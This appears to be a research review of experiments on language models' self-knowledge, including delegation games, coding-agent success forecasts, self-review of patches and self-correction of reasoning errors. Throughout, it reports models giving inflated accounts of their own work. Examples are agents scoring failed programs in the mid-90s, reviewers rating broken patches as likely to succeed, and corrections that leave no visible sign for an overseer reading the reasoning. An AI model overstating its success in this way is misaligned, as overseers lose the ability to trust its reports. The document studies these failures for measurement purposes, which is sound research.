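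In the Delegate Game, a model first sees how a teammate did on some sample questions. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming for the highest team score. A model that can tell which questions it will get wrong should pass on those. Ackerman had identified these questions in an earlier test, and controlled for clues such as topic and length that might make a question look hard to anyone.

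Many of the models, released between early 2024 and August 2025, were more likely than chance to delegate questions they had failed, but the effect was weak. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match between past failure and delegation, no model exceeded 0.3 on any of the four question sets. Newer models generally did better. Some models relied on misleading clues, for example by delegating questions with numerical answers even though they were better than average at them. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 delegated well enough for the team to outscore both the model alone and the teammate alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two question sets.

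A model can score low in this game for reasons other than poor self-knowledge. OpenAI's models tended not to delegate, even when the teammate was better. Models also changed their answers between the earlier test and the game on nearly 30% of the questions they answered themselves, so the earlier test did not fully predict which questions they would get wrong.

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answer. Ackerman shows the model a question it has answered before, without its answer, tells it that the answer was wrong, and asks for a different one. The model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it. For comparison, Ackerman also told models that their response had been lost and asked them to choose again. Several models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong, but at best half as often as they should have. For three OpenAI models,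 random choice, deliberately implausible answers or added noise could not explain the increase on either of two question sets.

*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication (2025)* takes the opposite view, that the true test is whether a model can put its confidence into words. That ability is more relevant when an overseer has to read the estimate, but the Delegate Game is closer to the decision a system has to make when it chooses its own tasks.

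### Mixed tasks and unused knowledge

Real tasks often need several skills at once. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested whether 16 models from eight laboratories could predict their success on such tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only leading proprietary model among them. Wang first used 5,000 questions to find each model's strong and weak areas among eight domains, then asked the models to forecast their success on 112 tasks that each combined two domains. All the models had average confidence above 73% and accuracy below 54%. Perhaps they did not allow for the extra chances to fail when a task has two parts. If each part succeeds 70% of the time, independently, both succeed only 49% of the time.

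Wang also concludes that models partly know their strong and weak domains, but the evidence is weaker. The study's main measure of self-knowledge, the "MIRROR gap", compares a model's accuracy when it bets points on its answers with its accuracy when it answers freely, so it does not test whether confidence matches accuracy. A more direct measure showed only weak correlations (0.02 to 0.18) between a model's accuracy in a domain and its caution on tasks that needed that domain's skills without naming the domain.

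The experiment on acting is more informative because it supplied the knowledge. Models worked through tasks with two parts and could attempt each part, use a tool or defer. Wang counted how often a model went ahead and failed on a part from one of its weak domains:

| Condition | Failures on weak-domain parts |
|---|---|
| No information about its abilities | 60.0% |
| Model sees its own scores by domain | 60.5% |
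| Model sees its scores and is told how to use them | 51.4% |
| An outside program decides from the scores | 14.3% |

The models had been shown their scores, so ignorance of them cannot explain the second result. Telling the models how to use the scores helped a little. Some of the large drop in the last row comes from how failures are counted, since parts that the program takes away from the model no longer count as the model's failures. The model would have handled about 39% of those parts without failing. A fairer comparison measures the whole system's success when whoever receives those parts also makes mistakes. With a substitute that was right half the time, overall success rose from 37.3% to 47.5%.

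### Comparisons with people

People's advantage over models in judging their own accuracy depends on the task. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias (2025)*, people answered 66% of yes-or-no questions correctly and estimated 70%. Models with similar accuracy were far more overconfident. People said the odds were even in about a third or more of their answers, which the models rarely did.

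Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, compared people with chatbots from 2023 to early 2025 in five studies. In one, participants guessed what 20 quick sketches showed, and estimated their total score before and after:

| | Correct | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemini | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |

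People's estimates became more accurate after they had done the task, while ChatGPT and Gemini became more overconfident. Gemini got fewer than one sketch in 20 right but afterwards estimated that it had got 14 right. Its confidence in individual guesses still had an AUROC of 0.74, close to ChatGPT's 0.76 and people's 0.79, so its more confident guesses were more likely to be right even though it greatly overestimated its total. In a trivia study, however, two Claude models' estimates improved after the task.

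In that trivia study, Claude Sonnet had an AUROC of 0.65 and people had 0.50. The questions were too hard for people, who got only 52% of them right, about what they would get by guessing between the two options. People can't tell which of their guesses will be right, so their AUROC is little evidence of how well they know their own abilities.

### What short questions leave out

A short question has a clear right answer, and researchers can easily repeat it to tell whether a wrong answer came from chance or a lack of knowledge. Answering it does not require a model to plan, recover from mistakes or notice after hours of work that an approach has failed. A forecast for a long task has to allow for obstacles that have not come up yet.

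For *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in August 2026 to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least an even chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each, then worked on them for up to three weeks with access to the literature and computing tools. After the researchers removed problems that were badly stated or already solved, 87 remained. The model's forecasts averaged 62%, but it settled nine problems (10%), with proofs that the proof checker Lean accepted.

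The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.351, worse than the 0.093 that a constant forecast of 10% would have scored. Their AUROC was 0.714, though this figure is uncertain because there were only nine successes. The ranking would still have saved effort, since the 17 problems rated at 75% or more included four of the nine successes. The model often mistook a promising first step for most of a proof. It reduced the problem it rated highest, at 90%, to a set of inequalities that it could not prove.

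An effect like the winner's curse probably exaggerates the overconfidence, because the model picked the problems for which its forecasts were high. Coding tasks chosen by other people avoid this bias and still require a model to plan and use tools.

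## Experiments with coding agents before, during and after a task

Programming suits experiments on self-assessment because tests can show whether code works. Researchers take tasks from a public benchmark, ask a model to estimate its chance of success, and compare the estimate with the results of tests the model cannot see.

### Forecasts for short programs

Barkan and colleagues ran three experiments on models released up to late 2025. The first used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 tasks that each require writing one Python function. Each model estimated its chance of solving each task in a single attempt and, in a separate session, wrote the code. The researchers told the models to think carefully and warned that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake".

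All the models, from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families, still overestimated how many tasks they would solve. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, so they predicted which tasks they would fail better than chance. Within the Llama and GPT families, more capable models did not tend to be less overconfident or have a higher AUROC. Each more capable Claude model was less overconfident than the one before, and AUROC tended to rise with capability, though most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

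### Nine contracts at a dollar each

Barkan and colleagues then tested whether models learn from failure by having each one act as a contractor. The model received nine BigCodeBench tasks, one at a time, and could accept or decline each. It earned $1 for an accepted task if its code passed every test and lost $1 if it did not. With each decision, it also estimated its chance of success. Its earlier forecasts, code and results stayed in the conversation, and the researchers instructed it to treat a failed contract as a sign of overconfidence.

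The researchers built the sequences from 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. Each sequence had nine tasks, each either solvable or not, which gives 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns. Every model worked through all 512, so half the contracts were solvable. A model that accepted or declined every contract would break even, while one that accepted only the contracts it could complete would earn an average of 50 cents per contract. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, got slightly altered versions of the sequences.

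This selection probably removes much of the luck from the outcomes, because a task that every model solves or every model fails is seldom borderline. It also prevents the experiment from testing whether a model has any special information about its own abilities, because a model could earn the full 50 cents by judging well which tasks are hard for language models in general.

The models' choices were consistent with their forecasts. For each model, the researchers looked for a cut-off in its forecast chance of success that separated the contracts it accepted from those it declined, and let the cut-off vary with the model's earnings so far. These cut-offs reproduced nearly all the choices. The choices also showed risk aversion, because the models accepted an even bet only at better than even odds. A model that accepts such a bet only when its forecast is above 70%, for instance, gives a lost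 dollar 2.3 times the weight of a gained one.

So the models chose sensibly given their forecasts, and lost money because the forecasts were too high. Barkan and colleagues take the match between forecasts and choices as evidence that stated confidence reflects whatever guides a model's decisions. But each model wrote its forecast just before its choice, on the same line, so the written number may have determined the choice.

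Experience changed some models far more than others. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted fewer contracts as the results came in, reached the ideal acceptance rate of about 50% by the fifth contract, and began to make money. GPT-4.1 barely changed, and its profit stayed near zero. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more on the ninth contract than on the first. Claude Opus 4, however, did worse than every Sonnet model.

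No model's average forecast fell to 50%, although even a short sequence of tasks gave strong evidence against high forecasts. A contractor with a 90% chance of success on every task would fail at least four of the first eight in about one in 200 sequences, while a model that accepted every task in this experiment would do so in nearly two-thirds of sequences.

Profits rose mainly because models declined more work, and only slightly because they got better at telling tasks apart. When half the tasks are solvable, the average profit per contract in dollars is

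(share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted) / 2.

Suppose a model forecasts a 95% chance of success on 80% of the solvable tasks and 50% of the unsolvable ones, and an 85% chance on all the others. Its AUROC is 0.65. If it accepts every task it rates above 60%, it accepts every contract and earns nothing. If experience then lowers all its forecasts by 30 points, to 65% and 55%, its AUROC stays the same, but with the same cut-off it accepts only the tasks in the higher group and earns (0.8 − 0.5) / 2, or 15 cents per contract offered.

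Declining contracts at random would not have helped, because it lowers both shares equally. From the start, the forecasts contained the information that made declining profitable, but they were so high that the model accepted almost every contract. Claude Sonnet 3.5's record is consistent with this. Over the nine contracts, its acceptance rate fell a lot, although its AUROC did not improve and its average forecast fell only somewhat. This can happen when many forecasts are just above the cut-off for accepting, since a small reduction then takes many of them below it.

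How much a model can earn through caution still depends on how well it ranks the tasks by its chance of success. In an earlier post on the same benchmark, *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) applied cut-offs to the models' forecasts instead of letting the models choose which tasks to accept. With a cut-off of 50%, GPT-4.1 accepted every task and earned nothing. With the best cut-off, 97%, it earned about 10 of the possible 50 cents, but finding that cut-off required knowing the true results. When solvable tasks were very rare or very common, even the best cut-off did no better than a strategy that ignored the forecasts.

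### Confidence after every tool call

Tasks with several steps let a model revise its estimate as it works. Barkan and colleagues studied this using 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix reported problems in real software. An agent could make up to 70 tool calls, each running a command or some Python code. After every call it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding, and it gave a last estimate after submitting its work. The researchers told the agent that the accuracy of these estimates counted, not whether it solved the task.

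When an agent finished early, the researchers carried its last estimate forward, so the figures for every step cover the same tasks. Lin and colleagues' warning that only long runs reach the late checkpoints therefore does not apply here.

All ten model versions, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, stayed overconfident throughout the task, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as agents learned more about each problem. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became much less overconfident, and every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident. Four of the ten, all from OpenAI, distinguished successes from failures significantly better after submission than after their first tool call. Models that reason at length before acting did no better than the others.

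The Claude Sonnet models' AUROC rose early in the task and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence at first climbed faster on tasks they went on to solve than on tasks they went on to fail, but the gap shrank as their confidence on the failed tasks caught up. An overseer would therefore have learned less from asking a Sonnet agent for its confidence late in a run than from asking early. Several of these models regained some ability to tell successes from failures when they reviewed their submitted work.

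### A forecast, a progress check and a review

Kaddour and colleagues made a similar comparison in February 2026 using harder tasks. They drew 100 at random from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution changes about 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of them, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27% and Gemini 3 Pro solved 22%.

A second agent, running on the same model as the coding agent, estimated the coding agent's chance of success. It did this before the task from the task and the existing code, partway through by checking the run, or afterward by reviewing the finished patch. The estimating agents could read files but not change them, which kept them from seeing test results. For finished patches, they estimated an average chance of success of 73% for GPT, 77% for Gemini and 61% for Claude.

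| Model and true success rate | Estimate | Overconfidence | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Forecast | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| | Review | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| | Bug-hunting review | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Forecast | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| | Review | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| | Bug-hunting review | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Forecast | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
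| | Review | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| | Bug-hunting review | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.26 |

Forecasting each model's overall success rate for every task would give a Brier score of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. Every row of the table is worse than that. Gemini's forecasts averaged 99%, so they could hardly vary with the difficulty of the task. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed patches were 0.7 or higher, but only 11% of the estimates for successful patches were below 0.3.

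For all three models, forecasts distinguished successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews did, even though only the reviewer had seen the patch. The 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily. For GPT, they are 0.50 to 0.75 for forecasts and 0.46 to 0.70 for reviews. If the two methods were equally good, forecasts would still come out ahead for all three models about one time in eight by chance, or more often if the models find the same tasks hard. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that forecasts are better, but stronger evidence that reading the patch did not help much. Theל second finding is more surprising, because chance events during a run can make the outcome hard to forecast, but the outcome is already settled by the time of the review.

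Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from what makes the task hard. One task asked for a new dark-mode setting in qutebrowser, a web browser. The forecaster gave it a 45% chance of success, because the agent would need to know the exact name of an option in Chromium, the software the browser is built on, and had nowhere to look it up. The reviewer saw code that looked sensible and gave it an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

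These reviewers could not run the code, but a working agent usually can, so the result may not hold for an agent that tests its own patch. Agents in Barkan and colleagues' third experiment could run their code, but most were no better at telling successes from failures at the end than at the start.

### Doubts that grow on every run

Kaddour's team also asked for estimates after 25%, 50% and 75% of each run. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% to 17%, and GPT's from 67% to 63% to 47%. Confidence fell on nearly every Claude run (97%) and most GPT runs (71%), whether or not they succeeded, so a fall alone would be a poor warning for an overseer. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on runs that succeeded (46 points) than on runs that failed (38 points). Its AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52 over the same period. Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

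Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell past its true success rate of 27% somewhere between the halfway and three-quarter marks. At that point Claude was not overconfident on average, but its estimates barely distinguished successful runs from failed ones.

Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell in this experiment, while the confidence of the Claude Sonnet models in Barkan and colleagues' experiment rose. The two experiments used different models, tasks and questions. Barkan's team asked the working agent how likely it was to resolve the issue. Kaddour and colleagues asked an observer, and told it to consider whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion. A prompt that mentions confusion may lead a model to find signs of it in almost any unfinished run. Neither study varied the wording of its mid-run question, so the cause of the difference is unknown.

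### Telling the reviewer to look for bugs

In one version of the review prompt, Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewer to find problems and report them before giving an estimate. This cut overconfidence by 13 to 15 points for all three models, but the reviews took longer and cost $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23.

One patch shows how bug hunting can work. Open Library, an online book catalogue, needed its search results to include a book's identifier from Project Runeberg, another online library. The agent's one-line patch added the identifier to the list of fields that the program fetches from its search index. An ordinary reviewer noticed that the program treated other libraries' identifiers the same way, and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer also checked get_doc, the function that uses the fetched fields to build the record the user receives. That function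 did not include the new identifier, so the user would never receive it. This reviewer gave the patch 25%, and the patch failed. Bug hunting does not always work this well. A bug-hunting reviewer still gave 85% to the broken login-service patch described at the start of the paper.

When most patches fail, any prompt that lowers the estimates will improve calibration, even if the reviewer finds no faults. Kaddour and colleagues therefore calculated how much each patch's estimate fell from the ordinary review to the bug-hunting one, and averaged these drops separately for patches that passed and patches that failed. The two averages will be equal if the prompt lowers every estimate alike, but the drop will be larger for the failed patches if the prompt helps the reviewer find real faults.

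| Model | Average drop, patches that passed | Average drop, patches that failed | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

The bug-hunting prompt seems to have lowered all of GPT's estimates by similar amounts. Rescaling the estimates from ordinary reviews to fit the outcomes improved calibration far more, with an ECE of 0.01 compared with 0.30 for bug hunting. But the ordinary reviews separated successes from failures poorly, with an AUROC of only 0.58, so the rescaling probably achieved its low ECE by moving most estimates close to the base rate of 35%.

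For Gemini and Claude, the drop was larger on failed patches, which suggests that the reviewers found real faults. Neither difference is statistically significant, and Gemini's is based on only 22 successful patches. Even if Claude's gain is real, bug hunting only brought its AUROC back to 0.64, the same as for its forecasts before any patch existed.

Taking the lower of the forecast and the ordinary review also improved calibration. According to the paper, the more cautious estimate was usually right when the two disagreed, but this would happen with almost any pair of estimates when about 70% of patches fail. The higher estimate, however, better distinguished successful patches from failed ones, with an AUROC of 0.68 for GPT and 0.65 for Claude, compared with 0.57 and 0.54 for the lower estimate.

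Asking several models did little to prevent wrong predictions. When all three made forecasts, the forecasts were on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. In bug-hunting reviews, the models agreed less often, on 44% of tasks, and were right on 38% of those.

In a smaller test with 25 tasks, both models were overconfident about their own patches and each other's, so a preference for their own work does not explain the overconfidence either. GPT put the chance of success at 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini put it at 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's. GPT's higher rating of its own patches may be partly justified, since GPT solved more tasks than Gemini in the main experiment.

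### Terminal tasks, tried 32 times

Kaddour and colleagues compared each estimate with a single run, so their results can't show how often a model that failed a task would have succeeded on another try. In *Blind Spots* (October 2026), Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary had three models attempt each task up to 32 times. The tasks involve typing commands into a terminal, for example to configure a server or process data. Two of the models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, are small enough to run on a personal device. Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained further on terminal work. The third model, GLM-5.2, is a leading open-weight model with 744 billion parameters.

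Before any attempt, each model read the task description and forecast its chance of success. The researchers asked five times and took the average. All three models were overconfident, by 13 to 41 percentage points. Adding the overconfidence to the success rate gives the average forecasts:

| Model | TBLite: solved | TBLite: forecast | Terminal-Bench 2.1: solved | Terminal-Bench 2.1: forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
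| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 62% | 77% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 32% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 22% | 63% |

The models' forecasts reflected the difficulty of the tasks much more than differences in ability between the models. All three models had lower success rates on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the harder benchmark, and their forecasts fell by most of the same amount. On TBLite, success rates differed by up to 31 percentage points between models, but forecasts by only up to 9, so GLM-5.2 was the least overconfident mainly because it solved more tasks. In one task from the paper, setting up a connection that requires users to log in, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

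On TBLite, GLM-5.2's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, slightly worse than the 0.20 it would have scored by always forecasting its overall success rate. The two small models scored about 0.30 and 0.40, worse than the roughly 0.25 for a constant forecast. Suvarna and colleagues do not report AUROC, so it is hard to tell how well any of the three models ranked the tasks by likelihood of success.

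The repeated attempts show that luck matters considerably in coding tasks. Qwen3.5-9B solved 42% of TBLite tasks on an average try but 85% at least once in 32 tries. If luck matters as much on SWE-bench Pro, it could partly explain the low AUROCs of Kaddour's forecasts. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), which estimates confidence from an agent's past results, found only a modest gain on SWE-bench Verified and attributes this to the difficulty of predicting whether a single patch will fail.

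Luck seems to matter less when a model writes a program in one go. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) gave older code models such as CodeLlama 50 attempts per task, and most tasks were either reliably solved or never solved. A good forecaster could have told these two groups apart, but the models' uncertainty scores for passing and failing programs overlapped. Recalibration corrected the degree of overconfidence but did not remove the overlap.

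Suvarna's team also tested whether models could recognise success after an attempt. Each model read the logs of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at the same task, scored them, and picked the best. On TBLite, a random pick would succeed 42% of the time and a perfect one 85%. Qwen3.5-9B's own picks succeeded 54% of the time, Tmax-9B's 55% and GLM-5.2's 65%. Because all the attempts were at the same task, a model could not beat a random pick just by estimating the task's difficulty. It had to find signs of success in the logs, which include the output of every command and any tests the agent ran. Kaddour's reviewers had only the patch and the code, which may be why reading the patch helped them so little.

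The scores themselves could still be far too high. On one task Qwen3.5-9B judged 31 of its 32 attempts successful, when only one was.

### Newer models

Few experiments cover models released since mid-2026. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports a preliminary test on ProgramBench, where an agent gets a finished program and its documentation and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. Afterwards, the agent scored its work from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared that score with the percentage of hidden tests the new program passed. The scores are estimates of quality rather than probabilities of success, so their errors are not directly comparable with the overconfidence figures above.

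Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 overrated their work by an average of 20 points. Their scores had little to do with how well they had done, and were often near 80 even when the program failed many tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also scored itself too high, sometimes in the mid-90s for programs that passed fewer than half the tests. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, usually scored itself more than 10 points too low. It gave itself 86 for each of two programs that passed 99.5% and 96.7% of the tests.

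Opus 5's better performance may be enough to explain its low self-scores, though it could also have learned caution. Opus 4.8 passed 65% of the tests on average and Opus 5 passed 97%, so a model that always gave itself about 85 would look overconfident with the first result and underconfident with the second. When Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tried to rebuild the programming language PHP, they passed only 7% and 14.5% of the tests. Each lowered its self-score, but only to around 70.

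The researchers saw a similar coincidence when they asked agents how long a task would take. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both tended to predict about an hour and a half, whatever the task. Opus 4.8's runs happened to average 85 minutes, so its forecasts looked accurate on average, while GPT-5.5's runs averaged 17.5 minutes and its forecasts were about four times too long. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on judging and managing time, but did not ask the models how well they had done.

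### Work other than coding

Nearly all these results concern software, where tests determine success. Estimates made afterwards look more useful in other kinds of tasks. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) had eight models control agents in a physical setting and asked them about their progress before, during and after each task. For all eight, judgments made afterwards were more accurate than forecasts. The models were still overconfident, and they overestimated their progress by 11 to 22 percentage points more in the later stages of a task than in the earlier ones.

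In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a much sharper contrast in web research, where an agent searches for the answer to a difficult question. Five open-weight models stated their confidence at every step. Halfway through, the average AUROC was no higher than 0.60, and 90% of the way through it was still below 0.70. At the final step it was 0.85, far higher than any figure in Kaddour's experiments.

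The mid-run estimates were poor largely because agents kept changing their approach. In one set of questions, 87% of runs included at least one change, and the average run had more than eight. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches. The first three searches used only some of the clues. The fourth combined them and led the agent to the right man, and its confidence rose to 95%. Its estimates for the first three searches were based on approaches it later abandoned, so they had little bearing on the result.

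Answers to research questions may also be easier to judge at the end of a task than code is, because an agent can check a candidate answer against every clue in the question, whereas a coding agent has to satisfy tests it has never seen. Li and colleagues found that using the agent's final confidence to decide whether to start again worked better than intervening partway through.

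## Experiments on finding errors in one's own reasoning

A low estimate of success can prompt an agent to start again, but it does not show what went wrong. To repair its work, a model has to notice that something is wrong, find the error and correct it, without changing answers that were already right. Researchers often call all of this "self-correction", but a model can have some of these skills without the others.

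Suppose a model works out 14 × 6 + 38 − 27 like this:

1. 14 × 6 = 84
2. 84 + 38 = 112
3. 112 − 27 = 85

Step 2 should give 122, and the answer should be 95. If the model checks its answer by subtracting 27 from 38 first and adding the result to 84, it gets 95. The mismatch shows that the solution contains an error, but not which step is wrong. The model might pick step 3, where the wrong answer appears, although the subtraction there is right. A different model might redo the sum and write 95, which corrects the error without identifying it. A model that rejected every solution would catch every error, but would also reject its right answers.

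*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested older models on school maths problems they had got wrong, and found mismatches between how often they recognised their errors and how often they corrected them. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% of its wrong solutions as wrong, but corrected 29% of them when told to check its work. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% and corrected 27%. Li tested recognition only on wrong solutions, so GPT-3.5's 82% may partly reflect a tendency to call any solution wrong.

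### Reviewing an answer without outside help

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) questioned earlier reports that models improve their answers by reviewing them, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. In those earlier experiments, researchers had used the answer key to stop the review as soon as the model had a right answer. This kept the model from changing right answers to wrong ones, so its score could not fall.

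Huang's team repeated the procedure with and without the key. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again in the light of the review, for up to two rounds. The table shows the percentage of right answers:

| Model and test | First answer | Reviewed, with answer key | Reviewed twice, no key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
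| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the maths problems. When it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right one with a wrong one than the reverse. The harm was less clear for GPT-4-Turbo, which lost between 0.5 and 3 points across three wordings of the review prompt, a small drop on a test of 200 questions. However, no wording produced a gain after two rounds.

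### Locating the first wrong step

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, separated finding a mistake from correcting it. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to puzzles such as sorting words alphabetically, and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. For four of the five kinds of puzzle, people marked the mistakes and almost always agreed. The best of five models, GPT-4, correctly located the mistake or reported that there was none in only 53% of solutions.

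The researchers then told PaLM 2 where the error was and had it rewrite that step and continue from there. This corrected 18% to 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the puzzle. Rewriting from a random step corrected 5% to 22%, so knowing the location helped more than just trying again.

Even with the true location, PaLM 2 spoiled up to 11% of answers that had been right despite a mistake along the way or had no mistake at all. The damage depends on how often the model is right to begin with. In a puzzle about tracking shuffled objects, rewriting fixed 44% of wrong answers and spoiled 7% of right ones. If a is the model's original accuracy, rewriting helps only when

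0.44 × (1 − a) > 0.07 × a,

which means an accuracy below about 87%. Tyen and colleagues calculate that a model starting at 50% would rise to 69%, while one starting at 99% would fall to 93%. The 7% comes from just three spoiled answers out of 45, so the exact cut-off is uncertain. But a system that improves itself will face the same problem, because it will have fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil.

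Newer models are better at locating errors but still unreliable. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests how well models judge the steps taken by agents that use tools. The strongest model, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error only 65.8% of the time. Later steps often go wrong because of an early mistake, and recognising that they are wrong is easier than finding the mistake that caused them.

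Small error rates per step also add up over a whole solution. *Hard2Verify* (2025) contains 200 solutions to difficult maths problems by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, averaging about nine steps each. Human experts marked 42% of the steps wrong. Claude got more than half of its steps right, but only four of its 72 solutions were entirely right. A checker that judged each step correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would judge all nine steps of a solution correctly only 39% of the time.

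Asking a model about each step separately can work even worse. *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (2026) tested this on three open models with questions that require several linked facts. The probability the models assigned to each step being true separated the first wrong step from right ones with an AUROC of about 0.51, almost the same as guessing.

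A model can also correct fewer of its errors when it is given its own guess about where they are. When Li gave models their own guesses as hints, GPT-3.5's correction rate fell from 27% to 15% and Claude 3 Haiku's from 29% to 13%. The third model tested, DeepSeek-Chat, corrected eight of its 30 errors with a hint and five without, although Li concludes that hints hurt all three models.

### The same error in a model's text and a user's

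Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models miss errors because the errors appear in their own text. In one version of each test, a user's message contains a wrong solution, and the model replies. In the other, the same wrong solution appears as the start of the model's own answer, and the model continues from there. Tsui records how often the model still reaches the right final answer, and defines the "blind spot" as

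1 − (success rate with the error in its own text / success rate with the error in the user's text).

A model that recovers from 80% of the errors in users' messages but only 20% of the same errors in its own text has a blind spot of 75%.

The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. Some of the errors were as simple as 1 + 1 = 3, so missing knowledge cannot explain why the models did not correct them. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89% on average.

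However, every solution in the benchmark contains an error, so a model is not penalized for treating every solution as wrong. "Wait" might also make a model abandon right answers, as the reviews in Huang's experiments did, but the benchmark cannot measure this.

Tsui also planted these errors, and many are not mistakes the models would make themselves. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models were therefore able to catch at least that share. They missed the other 90% or so whether the errors appeared as their own or as someone else's, perhaps because they did not know enough to recognise them.

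Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested whether models openly point out an error. They planted a false claim in a model's reasoning and told the model to audit its work. In other versions, they also repeated the claim word for word as a user's message, a tool's output or a note from memory. On 30 maths problems, Llama-3.3-70B never pointed out the error when the claim appeared only in its own reasoning, but did so on 87% of them when the claim also appeared as a memory note. In ten of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of the versions that repeated the claim significantly increased how often the model rejected it.

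The labels made little difference to the final answers. Often the model had worked out the right answer anyway, but an overseer reading its reasoning would see no sign that it had noticed its earlier claim was false.

Warning a model about possible errors in its reasoning did not have the same effect. With the claim left in its own reasoning, Qwen2.5-72B pointed out the error in 17% of problems under the ordinary audit instruction, 3% when the prompt warned that its previous thoughts might contain errors, and none when the prompt warned about the arithmetic.

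Another of Chen's tests is harder to reconcile with silent correction. On problems Qwen2.5-72B had solved correctly, a false claim planted in its own reasoning ended up in its final answer about 83% of the time, compared with at most 3.3% when the same claim came from an outside source. The main test used different prompts and problems, which may explain why the model corrected itself much more often there.

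### Reasoning models check often

Tsui found that reasoning models had a small or even negative blind spot for planted errors, meaning that some recovered more often from errors in their own text than from errors in a user's. In a small test by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 pointed out every planted error without relabelling, while Qwen3-30B did so 53% of the time.

These models also check their work without being told to. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, searched models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check". Such phrases appeared in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek-R1 models, but only 1% to 2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Reinforcement learning alone does not explain the difference, since Qwen2.5's developers had used it too.

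Most checks that a model makes after reaching an answer do little to improve it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied 3,427 maths solutions from each of eight reasoning models. More than 90% of the reflections after a first answer left it unchanged, and usually under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the text but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

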